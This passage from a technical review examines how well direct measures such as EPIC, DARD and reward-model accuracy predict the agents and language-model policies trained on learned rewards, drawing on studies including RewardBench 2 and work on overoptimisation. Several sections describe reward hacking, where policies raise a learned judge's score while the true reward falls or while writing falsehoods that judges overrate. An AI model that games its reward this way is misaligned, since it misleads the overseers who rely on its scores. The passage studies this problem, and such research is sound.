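| The same, with noise on impossible moves | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Network fitted to the shaped reward | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| The same, with impossible moves in its data | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

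In the balls task, the fitted network was about as far from the true reward by EPIC distance as an unrelated reward would be, yet agents trained on it did better than the control agents. In Reacher, the preference reward was closer than the fitted network by EPIC distance, although agents trained on it earned less than half as much true reward. By DARD distance, the fitted network was closer than an unrelated reward would be in the balls task, and closer than the preference reward in Reacher.

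However, the evidence that DARD orders learned rewards better is thin. Only two rewards in each task could realistically have been learned: the network fitted to ordinary moves and the one trained on preferences. EPIC also ordered these two correctly in the balls task, though only by 0.007, so DARD's advantage rests on one pair in Reacher. The size of a DARD distance is also a poor guide to the size of the loss. In Reacher, the return barely changed between distances of 0.031 and 0.050, but fell by 60% between 0.050 and 0.064. It would be hard to use these results to set a distance threshold for success.

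Results from Kharyal and colleagues offer a partial check on whether the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient agrees with the downstream test. Their method, R4, learns a reward from ratings such as "bad" and "good" by training the predicted returns of trajectories to follow the order of their ratings. They compared it with an older rating method and three preference methods on six simulated robot tasks, using feedback from a program. R4's agents reached significantly higher final returns in four of the six tasks. R4's rewards were also generally better aligned with the true reward than those of the other methods, as measured by the coefficient.

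The same method therefore tends to do best on both the coefficient and the returns, but this doesn't establish that the two measures rank all five methods alike. The agents in the six-task comparison are co-trained, so their returns partly reflect earlier versions of the reward. R4 also has a built-in advantage on the coefficient because it is trained to rank behaviour correctly. Kharyal and colleagues separately ran a downstream test, training new agents on frozen rewards in three tasks. In each task, agents trained on R4's rewards learned faster or reached higher final returns than agents trained on the older rating method's rewards.

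### Better agents without closer rewards

Most of the learned rewards above came from data labelled with the true reward, but a language model that writes a reward from a task description has no such labels. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* followed four reward-writing systems on ten Meta-World and four MuJoCo tasks, with ten searches per task. After each of five rounds, it computed the EPIC distance between the round's best reward and the benchmark's dense reward.

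On Meta-World, the average distance was about 0.2 for three of the systems and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On MuJoCo, the averages were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. All four systems therefore wrote rewards that resembled the benchmark's.

Further rounds of search rarely brought the learned rewards closer to the true reward. Among the 40 combinations of system and Meta-World task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. Chance alone would produce about one of each. On MuJoCo, the distance fell for only one system, by 0.10, mainly on two tasks where its first rewards had been hardly better than random.

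Distance was also almost unrelated to how well the trained agents did. The Spearman correlation between distance and the rank of the benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo. On single tasks it reached −0.4 and +0.4, so on some tasks agents trained on more distant rewards tended to do better.

This result is partly compatible with the PointMaze result. The PointMaze rewards ranged from nearly perfect to useless, and distance separated the best from the worst but not the rewards within a group. The systems here produced a narrower range of mostly plausible rewards. In several Meta-World tasks, nearly every agent succeeded, so there was little variation in scores for distance to predict.

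The distance and the score are also measured against different targets. On Meta-World, the score is the success flag, but the distance is measured from a dense reward that grades reaching, grasping and placing in one particular way. A reward that weights these stages differently can still teach an arm to open a drawer, but EPIC counts the difference in weights as distance unless that difference has the form of potential shaping.

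The transitions are also a limitation because they came from competent policies and leave out most of the early failures that a new agent has to learn from. The distance could therefore hardly reflect how well a reward guides a new agent. The calculation was also rougher than in the original work, using 128 samples to remove shaping, compared with the 32,768 that Gleave and colleagues used. Better coverage might reveal a stronger relationship, but choosing among these rewards by the distances BIRD computed would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

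McKinney and colleagues found a similar gap in their 10-by-10 grid. Training can't have caused it, because they solved directly for a near-optimal policy under each learned reward. After about 400,000 steps of training the co-trained agent, the EPIC distance of the learned reward began to grow, but the fresh agents did no worse. The extra error was presumably in places where it didn't change the route to the corner, although the paper doesn't show where it was.

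### How a wrong reward can train a good agent

Suppose an agent chooses on each step which of three rooms to be in next, and earns that room's reward.

| Room | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 |

This is a numerical version of the example from Gleave and colleagues in which the learned reward swaps the second and third choices. With equal weight on all moves, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of −0.34 and an EPIC distance of 0.82. An unrelated reward would have a distance of 0.71, so by this measure the learned reward is worse than an unrelated one. Yet the best policy under either reward is to go to A and stay there. A new agent that learns this policy has zero regret and passes the downstream test.

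The mistake costs nothing while A is open. If A closes, the agent loses 0.9 on every step, the most it could lose.

A mistake that makes a room look better than A can change the best policy. If the learned reward for C were 1.1, the best policy would be to stay in C, and the reward could pass only if the agent never discovered that room. A longer training run or an algorithm that explores more could then make the same reward fail. Mirage contains a mistake of this kind, and returns of about −30 suggest that the agents trained on it found the distant spot.

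### How a right reward can fail to train one

The opposite disagreement appeared in the GRACE experiments, where a language model's reward code sorted the held-out states perfectly but sometimes failed to train agents. In a task with two doors to open, agents got stuck. Sapora and colleagues then showed the language model complete demonstrations with the reward its code gave each state, and told it to make the reward rise steadily through each demonstration. Agents trained on the rewritten reward learned faster and reached a 100% success rate.

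A lock with three states (closed, half-open and open) shows how a reward can be correct and still hard to learn from. The lock has 100 buttons. When it is closed, one button moves it to half-open. When it is half-open, one button opens it, which ends the episode. Any other press leaves the lock closed or closes it again. The true reward is 1 for opening the lock and 0 otherwise.

An agent that presses buttons at random needs $100+100^2=10{,}100$ presses on average to make two correct ones in a row and receive a reward. With a budget of 5,000 presses, about 61% of such agents never receive one. A learned reward identical to the true one would therefore usually fail to train an agent on this budget, even though its distance from the true reward is 0.

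Now let the half-open state have a potential of 0.5 or −0.5, with a potential of 0 in the other two states and $\gamma=1$.

| Move | True reward | Potential of 0.5 | Potential of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed to closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed to half-open | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Half-open to closed | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half-open to open | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Opening the lock earns a total of 1 under all three rewards, and the EPIC distance between any two of them is 0, but agents will learn from them very differently. With a potential of 0.5, the agent finds the first button after about 100 presses. If it remembers that button, each further attempt takes two presses, so it needs about 200 more to find the second one. With a potential of −0.5, pressing the correct first button gives the agent a reward of −0.5. An agent that mostly repeats what has worked best so far will avoid that button and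 may never receive the reward of 1.5 for pressing the second.

When the true reward is the sparse one, control agents fail too, which at least gives a warning. The test is more misleading if the benchmark's own reward has the helpful shaping and the learned reward has the harmful kind. The control agents then succeed and the fresh agents fail, even though the distance between the two rewards is 0.

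The bouncing-balls task shows the reverse. Its true reward is given only for reaching the goal, and agents trained on it scored 9.6, lower than agents trained on any other reward in the table. Even agents trained on the preference reward, which had a DARD distance of 0.110, scored 10.8.

A sparse reward doesn't fully explain the GRACE failure, because control agents trained on the benchmark's own sparse reward opened both doors every time. The first version of the code may also have rewarded some intermediate behavior that kept the agents from succeeding, which its perfect accuracy on held-out states couldn't rule out. Rewriting the code so that the reward rises along an expert's path could change which policy is best, because such a reward isn't necessarily potential-based shaping. The agents' true success rate is the evidence that the rewriting did no harm here.

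### How a low average error can hide a high regret

A reward can also score well on a direct check and fail to train good agents because it is wrong in a place the check hardly covers. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove two results about this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Both concern the learned reward's expected test error, its average error on new data from the same distribution as its training data.

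- If the expected test error is low enough, the worst-case regret is guaranteed to be low.
- For any fixed expected test error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward with that error can produce a policy with high regret.

The two results are compatible because they fix different quantities first. The first starts with a given data distribution and requires an error small enough for it, while the second starts with a given error, which is unsafe for distributions that have too little data in certain places. Fluri and colleagues call the outcome an error-regret mismatch and attribute it mainly to the agent's behaviour changing during training, which takes the agent away from what the data covered.

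A choice between two doors illustrates both results. The left door has a true reward of 1, and the right door has a true reward of 0. A fraction $p$ of the data is about the right door. Suppose the learned reward is exact for the left door but gives 1.2 for the right one. Its expected absolute error is $1.2p$. The policy that maximizes it takes the right door, so that policy has a regret of 1.

Suppose first that the data is fixed at $p=0.01$, so errors on the right door have a weight of only 0.01. For the learned reward to favour the right door, its errors on the two doors must add up to at least 1. The expected error is lowest when all of this error is on the right door, so it must be at least 0.01. Any reward with a lower expected error has zero regret, which is the guarantee in the first result. If $p$ were 0, no expected error would be low enough to guarantee zero regret, so the guarantee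 requires data about both doors.

If the permitted error is instead fixed at 0.001 and the right-hand door makes up 0.05% of the data, the same faulty reward has an expected error of 0.0006, which is within the limit, but its regret is still 1. Data like this is realistic because the right-hand door is the wrong choice, and a competent agent rarely takes it. A held-out test set of 500 choices would have a 78% chance of containing no example of that door.

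EPIC's regret bound has the same weakness because it grows with $K$, a cap on how many times more often a policy may make a move than the coverage distribution does. If the right door makes up 0.05% of that distribution and the learned reward's best policy always takes it, $K$ is at least 2,000, so the bound allows high regret even when the EPIC distance is small.

Some training methods penalise the agent for moving away from its starting policy $\pi_0$, which might seem to solve the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar mismatches remain. In one common form, with a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

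$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the data came from the starting policy, which takes the right door 0.05% of the time. Let $\beta$ be 0.1 and the learned reward for the right door be 2. The expected error is only 0.001. But the learned reward for the right door is 1 higher than for the other door, which multiplies the odds of taking the right door by $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$, so the penalised agent takes it in 92% of episodes.

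In a table of results, the faulty door reward would look much like the sparse lock reward, since both would show a small error and a bad agent. The fresh agent's return under the learned reward distinguishes them. For the door reward, it is higher than the return of an agent that takes the left door, while for the lock reward, it is lower than the return of an agent that opens the lock.

### Too strict, too lenient or measuring different things

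One explanation for the disagreements is that direct measures are too strict. In the balls task, the reward with noise on impossible moves had an EPIC distance of 0.64, but agents trained on it were among the best. The small grid and the many rewards in BIRD that trained good agents without getting closer to the benchmark's reward also support this explanation. Someone who needs one agent for one unchanging environment has little reason to reject these rewards. DARD removes some of this excess strictness by concentrating on moves that are possible or nearly so, but it would still count the mistake about rooms B and C.

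The downstream test may also be too lenient. The clearest support comes from rewards that passed but turned out to be flawed, such as the corrected glucose reward of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues and the grid reward that Michaud and colleagues examined. These cases show that a pass can be misleading, but not that a small distance would have been a better guide.

The PointMaze experiment comes closest to testing that, because Gleave and colleagues computed the distances in one maze and trained agents both there and in a second maze. But the rewards that failed in the second maze had also failed in the first, so an ordinary downstream test in the first maze would have detected the same problem.

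Neither explanation is needed when a correct reward fails to train an agent. EPIC ignores potential shaping by design, but an agent's progress can depend heavily on it. More accurate distances wouldn't remove this disagreement, though longer training might. In the mismatches Fluri and colleagues describe, by contrast, the learned reward's best policy is bad, and a direct measure that covers enough of the neglected behaviour should agree with the downstream test.

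Good agents trained on distant rewards are harder to interpret, because the existing results can't show whether the distance is too strict or the downstream test too lenient. To find out, an experiment could take rewards from BIRD that trained equally good agents but lie at different distances from the benchmark's reward, then train new agents on each in a changed environment, such as one with a different arm or an obstacle in front of the drawer. If the closer rewards did better there, the distance would have reflected mistakes that the first test missed. If they did no better, that would suggest the distance was counting differences that don't matter, at least for changes of that kind.

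## The same test for the reward models of language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also trains language models on rewards learned from preferences. Instead of clips, people compare answers to the same prompt, and the policy is a language model trained to write answers that score highly. The learned reward, called a reward model, is usually also a language model, with an extra output that gives one number for a whole answer.

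The downstream test works in the same way, with these substitutions:

| In games and mazes | With language models |
|---|---|
| Environment seed | Prompt |
| Fresh agent | New copy of a pretrained language model |
| True reward | Human votes, tasks with checkable answers, or a larger learned judge |
| Control agent | A copy trained directly on the larger judge |
| Direct measure | Accuracy, the share of labelled answer pairs that the reward model puts in the right order |

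A new prompt can change the task itself, for example from writing a proof to writing a poem, whereas a new environment seed changes only details such as the layout of a maze. The result can therefore depend heavily on which prompts are used to collect the reward model's data, which are used to train the policy and which are used to test it.

A policy with random weights would write gibberish, so training starts from a pretrained model that already answers fairly well. The policy is new only in that it hasn't trained on earlier versions of the reward. Because of this warm start, passing the test is weaker evidence that the reward is good, and the result also depends on the choice of pretrained model.

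The true reward is also less certain. A program can check whether an agent reached an exit, but there is no formula for how good a story is. Human votes are expensive, so many experiments use a learned judge instead, which can be wrong.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which the policy generates N answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. No weights change, so this takes far less computation than training. But it tests only whether the reward model can select good answers from those the policy already generates. PPO, the algorithm from the control experiments, trains the policy on the scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, making the better-scoring answer more likely relative to the other.

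### A larger reward model as the true reward

Later studies take the learned-judge design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking the true reward throughout training would have required too many human labels, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on up to 90% of them. The researchers then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

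As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. They described its change from the start with two formulas,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-N is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 for $N=1{,}000$ and 10 for $N=60{,}000$. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $N=60{,}000$.

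Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping training early, and didn't raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance from that point.

All these results are relative to the gold model. If a policy learns to write confident falsehoods that both the small reward model and the gold model overrate, the gold score goes up and the small model passes the test. This is a real risk because the small models were trained on the gold model's labels and have the same architecture.

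### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold judge for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. They then computed each policy's normalised score, using the starting policy in place of the random agent.

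Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of labelled answer pairs, had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N and 0.61 with those of PPO. Based on the Kendall correlations, ranking the reward models by accuracy ordered about 83% of pairs correctly for best-of-N and 73% for PPO. These figures may overstate how well accuracy predicts results for public reward models, which differ in many ways, because the ten models tested differed mainly in how much label noise they had learned from.

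The correlation also depended on the prompts. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, but only at 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect each other during PPO training. When they replaced some of the accuracy test's prompts with paraphrases, accuracy became a worse predictor of PPO results.

Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. The model then orders 75% of random answer pairs correctly, and selecting answers whose score is higher by 1 raises their average true reward by 0.5. More optimisation would therefore always raise the true reward, though by less than it raises the score. But Wen and colleagues found that, among cases with similar accuracy, optimisation hardly lowered the gold score in some and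 clearly lowered it in others. Accuracy averages over errors, so a reward model can be accurate overall and still be wrong about the answers that optimisation selects, a mismatch that Fluri and colleagues proved possible.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judges instead of a learned one. Nine public reward models each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers then trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, one on each reward model's choices. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote, and collected 12,190 votes.

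The best copy got a rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model, which means people would prefer the copy's answer about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored between 1172 and 1176, so training had not measurably improved them. The copy trained on the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, got the lowest rating.

Accuracy on 16,038 human preference pairs predicted these ratings better than any other measure Frick and colleagues compared, with a correlation of about 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. But with only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures inflates the correlation. DPO also used each reward model only once, to label a fixed set of answers,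 which limited how far training could exploit the reward model's errors. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model.

Other papers have tried to build better predictors. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduced RewardMATH, a benchmark that compares one correct solution with several wrong ones. It reports that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlate only weakly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim et al., 2025) recommends using the degree of overoptimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks but not as the goal. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

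*R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their verdicts. On three benchmarks, the correlation between the models' accuracy and the quality of the policies trained with them was between 0.22 and 0.38. On one of these benchmarks, a score that also reflects whether the written reasons are sound had a correlation of 0.95. The accuracies on that benchmark were all between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. The 0.95 comes from the paper that proposed the score, and a different choice of reward models could change it.

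### RewardBench 2

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models with both best-of-N and PPO. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. The researchers checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty common tests of language models, which serves the same purpose as holding out environment seeds.

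For best-of-N, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available model. Their average scores on seven tests correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got most of the 16 right, which left the reward models little to choose between.

For PPO, they trained the same Tulu model separately with each of 17 reward models and averaged each trained model's scores on nine tests. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 before this training. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tests, so its scores aren't comparable with the PPO scores.

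| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Tulu family, trained on data that match the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but with low accuracy | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| From the Tulu family, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

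The three inaccurate reward models, trained on flipped preferences, improved the policy by 2.3 points at most, and the worst made it 16 points worse. A low benchmark score is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score doesn't guarantee a good policy. Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points and PPO results by only 1.2, with no clear relation between them. Across the 14 reward models that score 49.8 or more, the correlation between the benchmark and PPO is −0.72. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

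Once accuracy was reasonable, it mattered less than whether the reward model came from the same family as the policy and whether its training prompts resembled those used for PPO. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest accuracy and the best results in best-of-16, but PPO on them added only 0.4 to 2.3 points. They could evidently judge the Tulu model's initial answers, so the problem must have arisen during PPO, perhaps because the answers changed. A mismatch between the two sets of prompts is similar to training an agent on environment seeds that supplied none of the reward's data.

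The evidence on families comes from three reward models with the same starting point, but the gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They report the best checkpoint across various settings, which inflates the PPO scores somewhat. They advise reusing the recipe of a high-scoring reward model with one's own starting model and prompts, rather than using the finished reward model.

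People want benchmark accuracy to work as a substitute for the downstream test because it takes far less computation. Scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the benchmark takes about eight minutes, while each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. If the benchmark runs on one GPU, the downstream test takes about 5,800 times as much computation, even with a single training seed.

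### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but many training algorithms also depend on the gaps between them. In a simplified policy that stores one adjustable number for each possible answer, training changes the number for answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of that answer, $r(y)$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score.

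Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a mediocre answer or a good one, and never writes gibberish. One reward model scores gibberish at 0, the mediocre answer at 0.98 and the good one at 1. Another scores them at 0, 0.1 and 1. Both rank the answers perfectly and use the whole range from 0 to 1. But the rate for the good answer is $0.5\times0.01=0.005$ under the first and $0.5\times0.45=0.225$ under the second, so the policy initially learns 45 times faster from the second.

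Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, express this through reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers the policy is likely to write. They prove a lower limit on the time needed for a given improvement, which is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. In the example, the variances are 0.0001 and 0.2025, so the limit is about 13 times higher for the first reward model.

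The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a public reward model as the gold judge. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers. A sixth was the gold judge with its scores squeezed closer together, which kept its accuracy at 100% but reduced its variance. The policy improved much more slowly when trained with this sixth model than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in the gold score, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

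The negative correlation partly reflects the squeezed model, which the researchers built to separate accuracy from variance. Razin and colleagues say that accuracy isn't always negatively related to improvement, and that more accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit. For about the first two passes, a learned reward model trained the policy faster than the gold judge did. With longer training, that policy's gold score levelled off sooner and could fall. A control policy trained on the gold judge can therefore look too weak if the test stops early.

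Variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and the score it gave rose most during training, but it was inaccurate and the gold score did not rise with it. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This may partly explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results.

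Some errors in a reward model can even help training. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer 60% of the time, a bad one 39% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.31, so the formula gives a rate of 0.114 for the mediocre answer and 0.007 for the excellent one. Training mostly makes the mediocre answer more common. If a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0, its rate becomes slightly negative, and only the excellent answer becomes more common.

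In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that mediocre answers can delay training for an arbitrarily long time in this way. They also show that errors on very unlikely answers have little effect over a limited period of training. They therefore designed accuracy measures that weight each mistake by its expected harm. These usually correlated better with the trained policies' performance than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

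### Judges that reason before they answer

A generative reward model reads two answers and writes which one is better. It can give the verdict at once or write out its reasoning first. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared the two kinds on creative writing, using only Qwen3 models.

Their gold judge has 32 billion parameters and answers without reasoning. It learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. The gold judge then labelled more pairs, and smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from those labels. The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size.

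The researchers then trained policies with an online form of DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the small judge chose between them, and the policy trained on that choice. The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted these comparisons into Elo ratings.

Answer-only judges produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead over all eight was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, where the reasoning judge led by 35 points. In five of the eight settings, the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero. These intervals account for chance in the comparisons but not in training, since each setting had only one run with each kind of judge.

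The runs in which both judge and policy had 4 billion parameters show how training with the more accurate judge led to a worse policy. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same steps, its rating from the judge that trained it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The Atari agents' learned reward also kept rising while their true reward fell.

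By step 460, a policy trained by the same reasoning model, which this time had not been trained as a judge, was ahead at 542. That lead is weak evidence, because ten steps earlier it had trailed 414 to 577. With answer-only judges, the policy peaked at 961 when the judge was trained and 476 when it was not. Training the judge therefore raised the peak for both kinds of judge, but by much more for the answer-only judge.

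More training also made a reasoning judge more accurate, from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the answer-only judge with 14 billion parameters did best. Among reasoning judges, the one with 8 billion parameters slightly outperformed the one with 14 billion.

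These results don't show that reasoning itself is harmful. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, so the training method could explain the difference. The gold judge could also favour the answer-only judges because it shares their format and type of training. The gold judge's accuracy, the small judges' accuracy and the policies' ratings were all measured on the same 1,000 story pairs or their prompts, so they are not independent checks.

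The stories are another reason for caution. In one setting, 94% of the stories that the answer-only policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. Few readers would want a collection of such stories, but the gold judge rated this policy highly.

Raychev and colleagues also had a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compare stories from two of the settings. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%). They call the result inconclusive, but the gold ratings in those two settings imply that the answer-only policy should win about 60 of 80, which is well outside the interval. A noisier judge would bring the win rate closer to 50%, but part of the answer-only policy's advantage may exist only in the gold judge's ratings.
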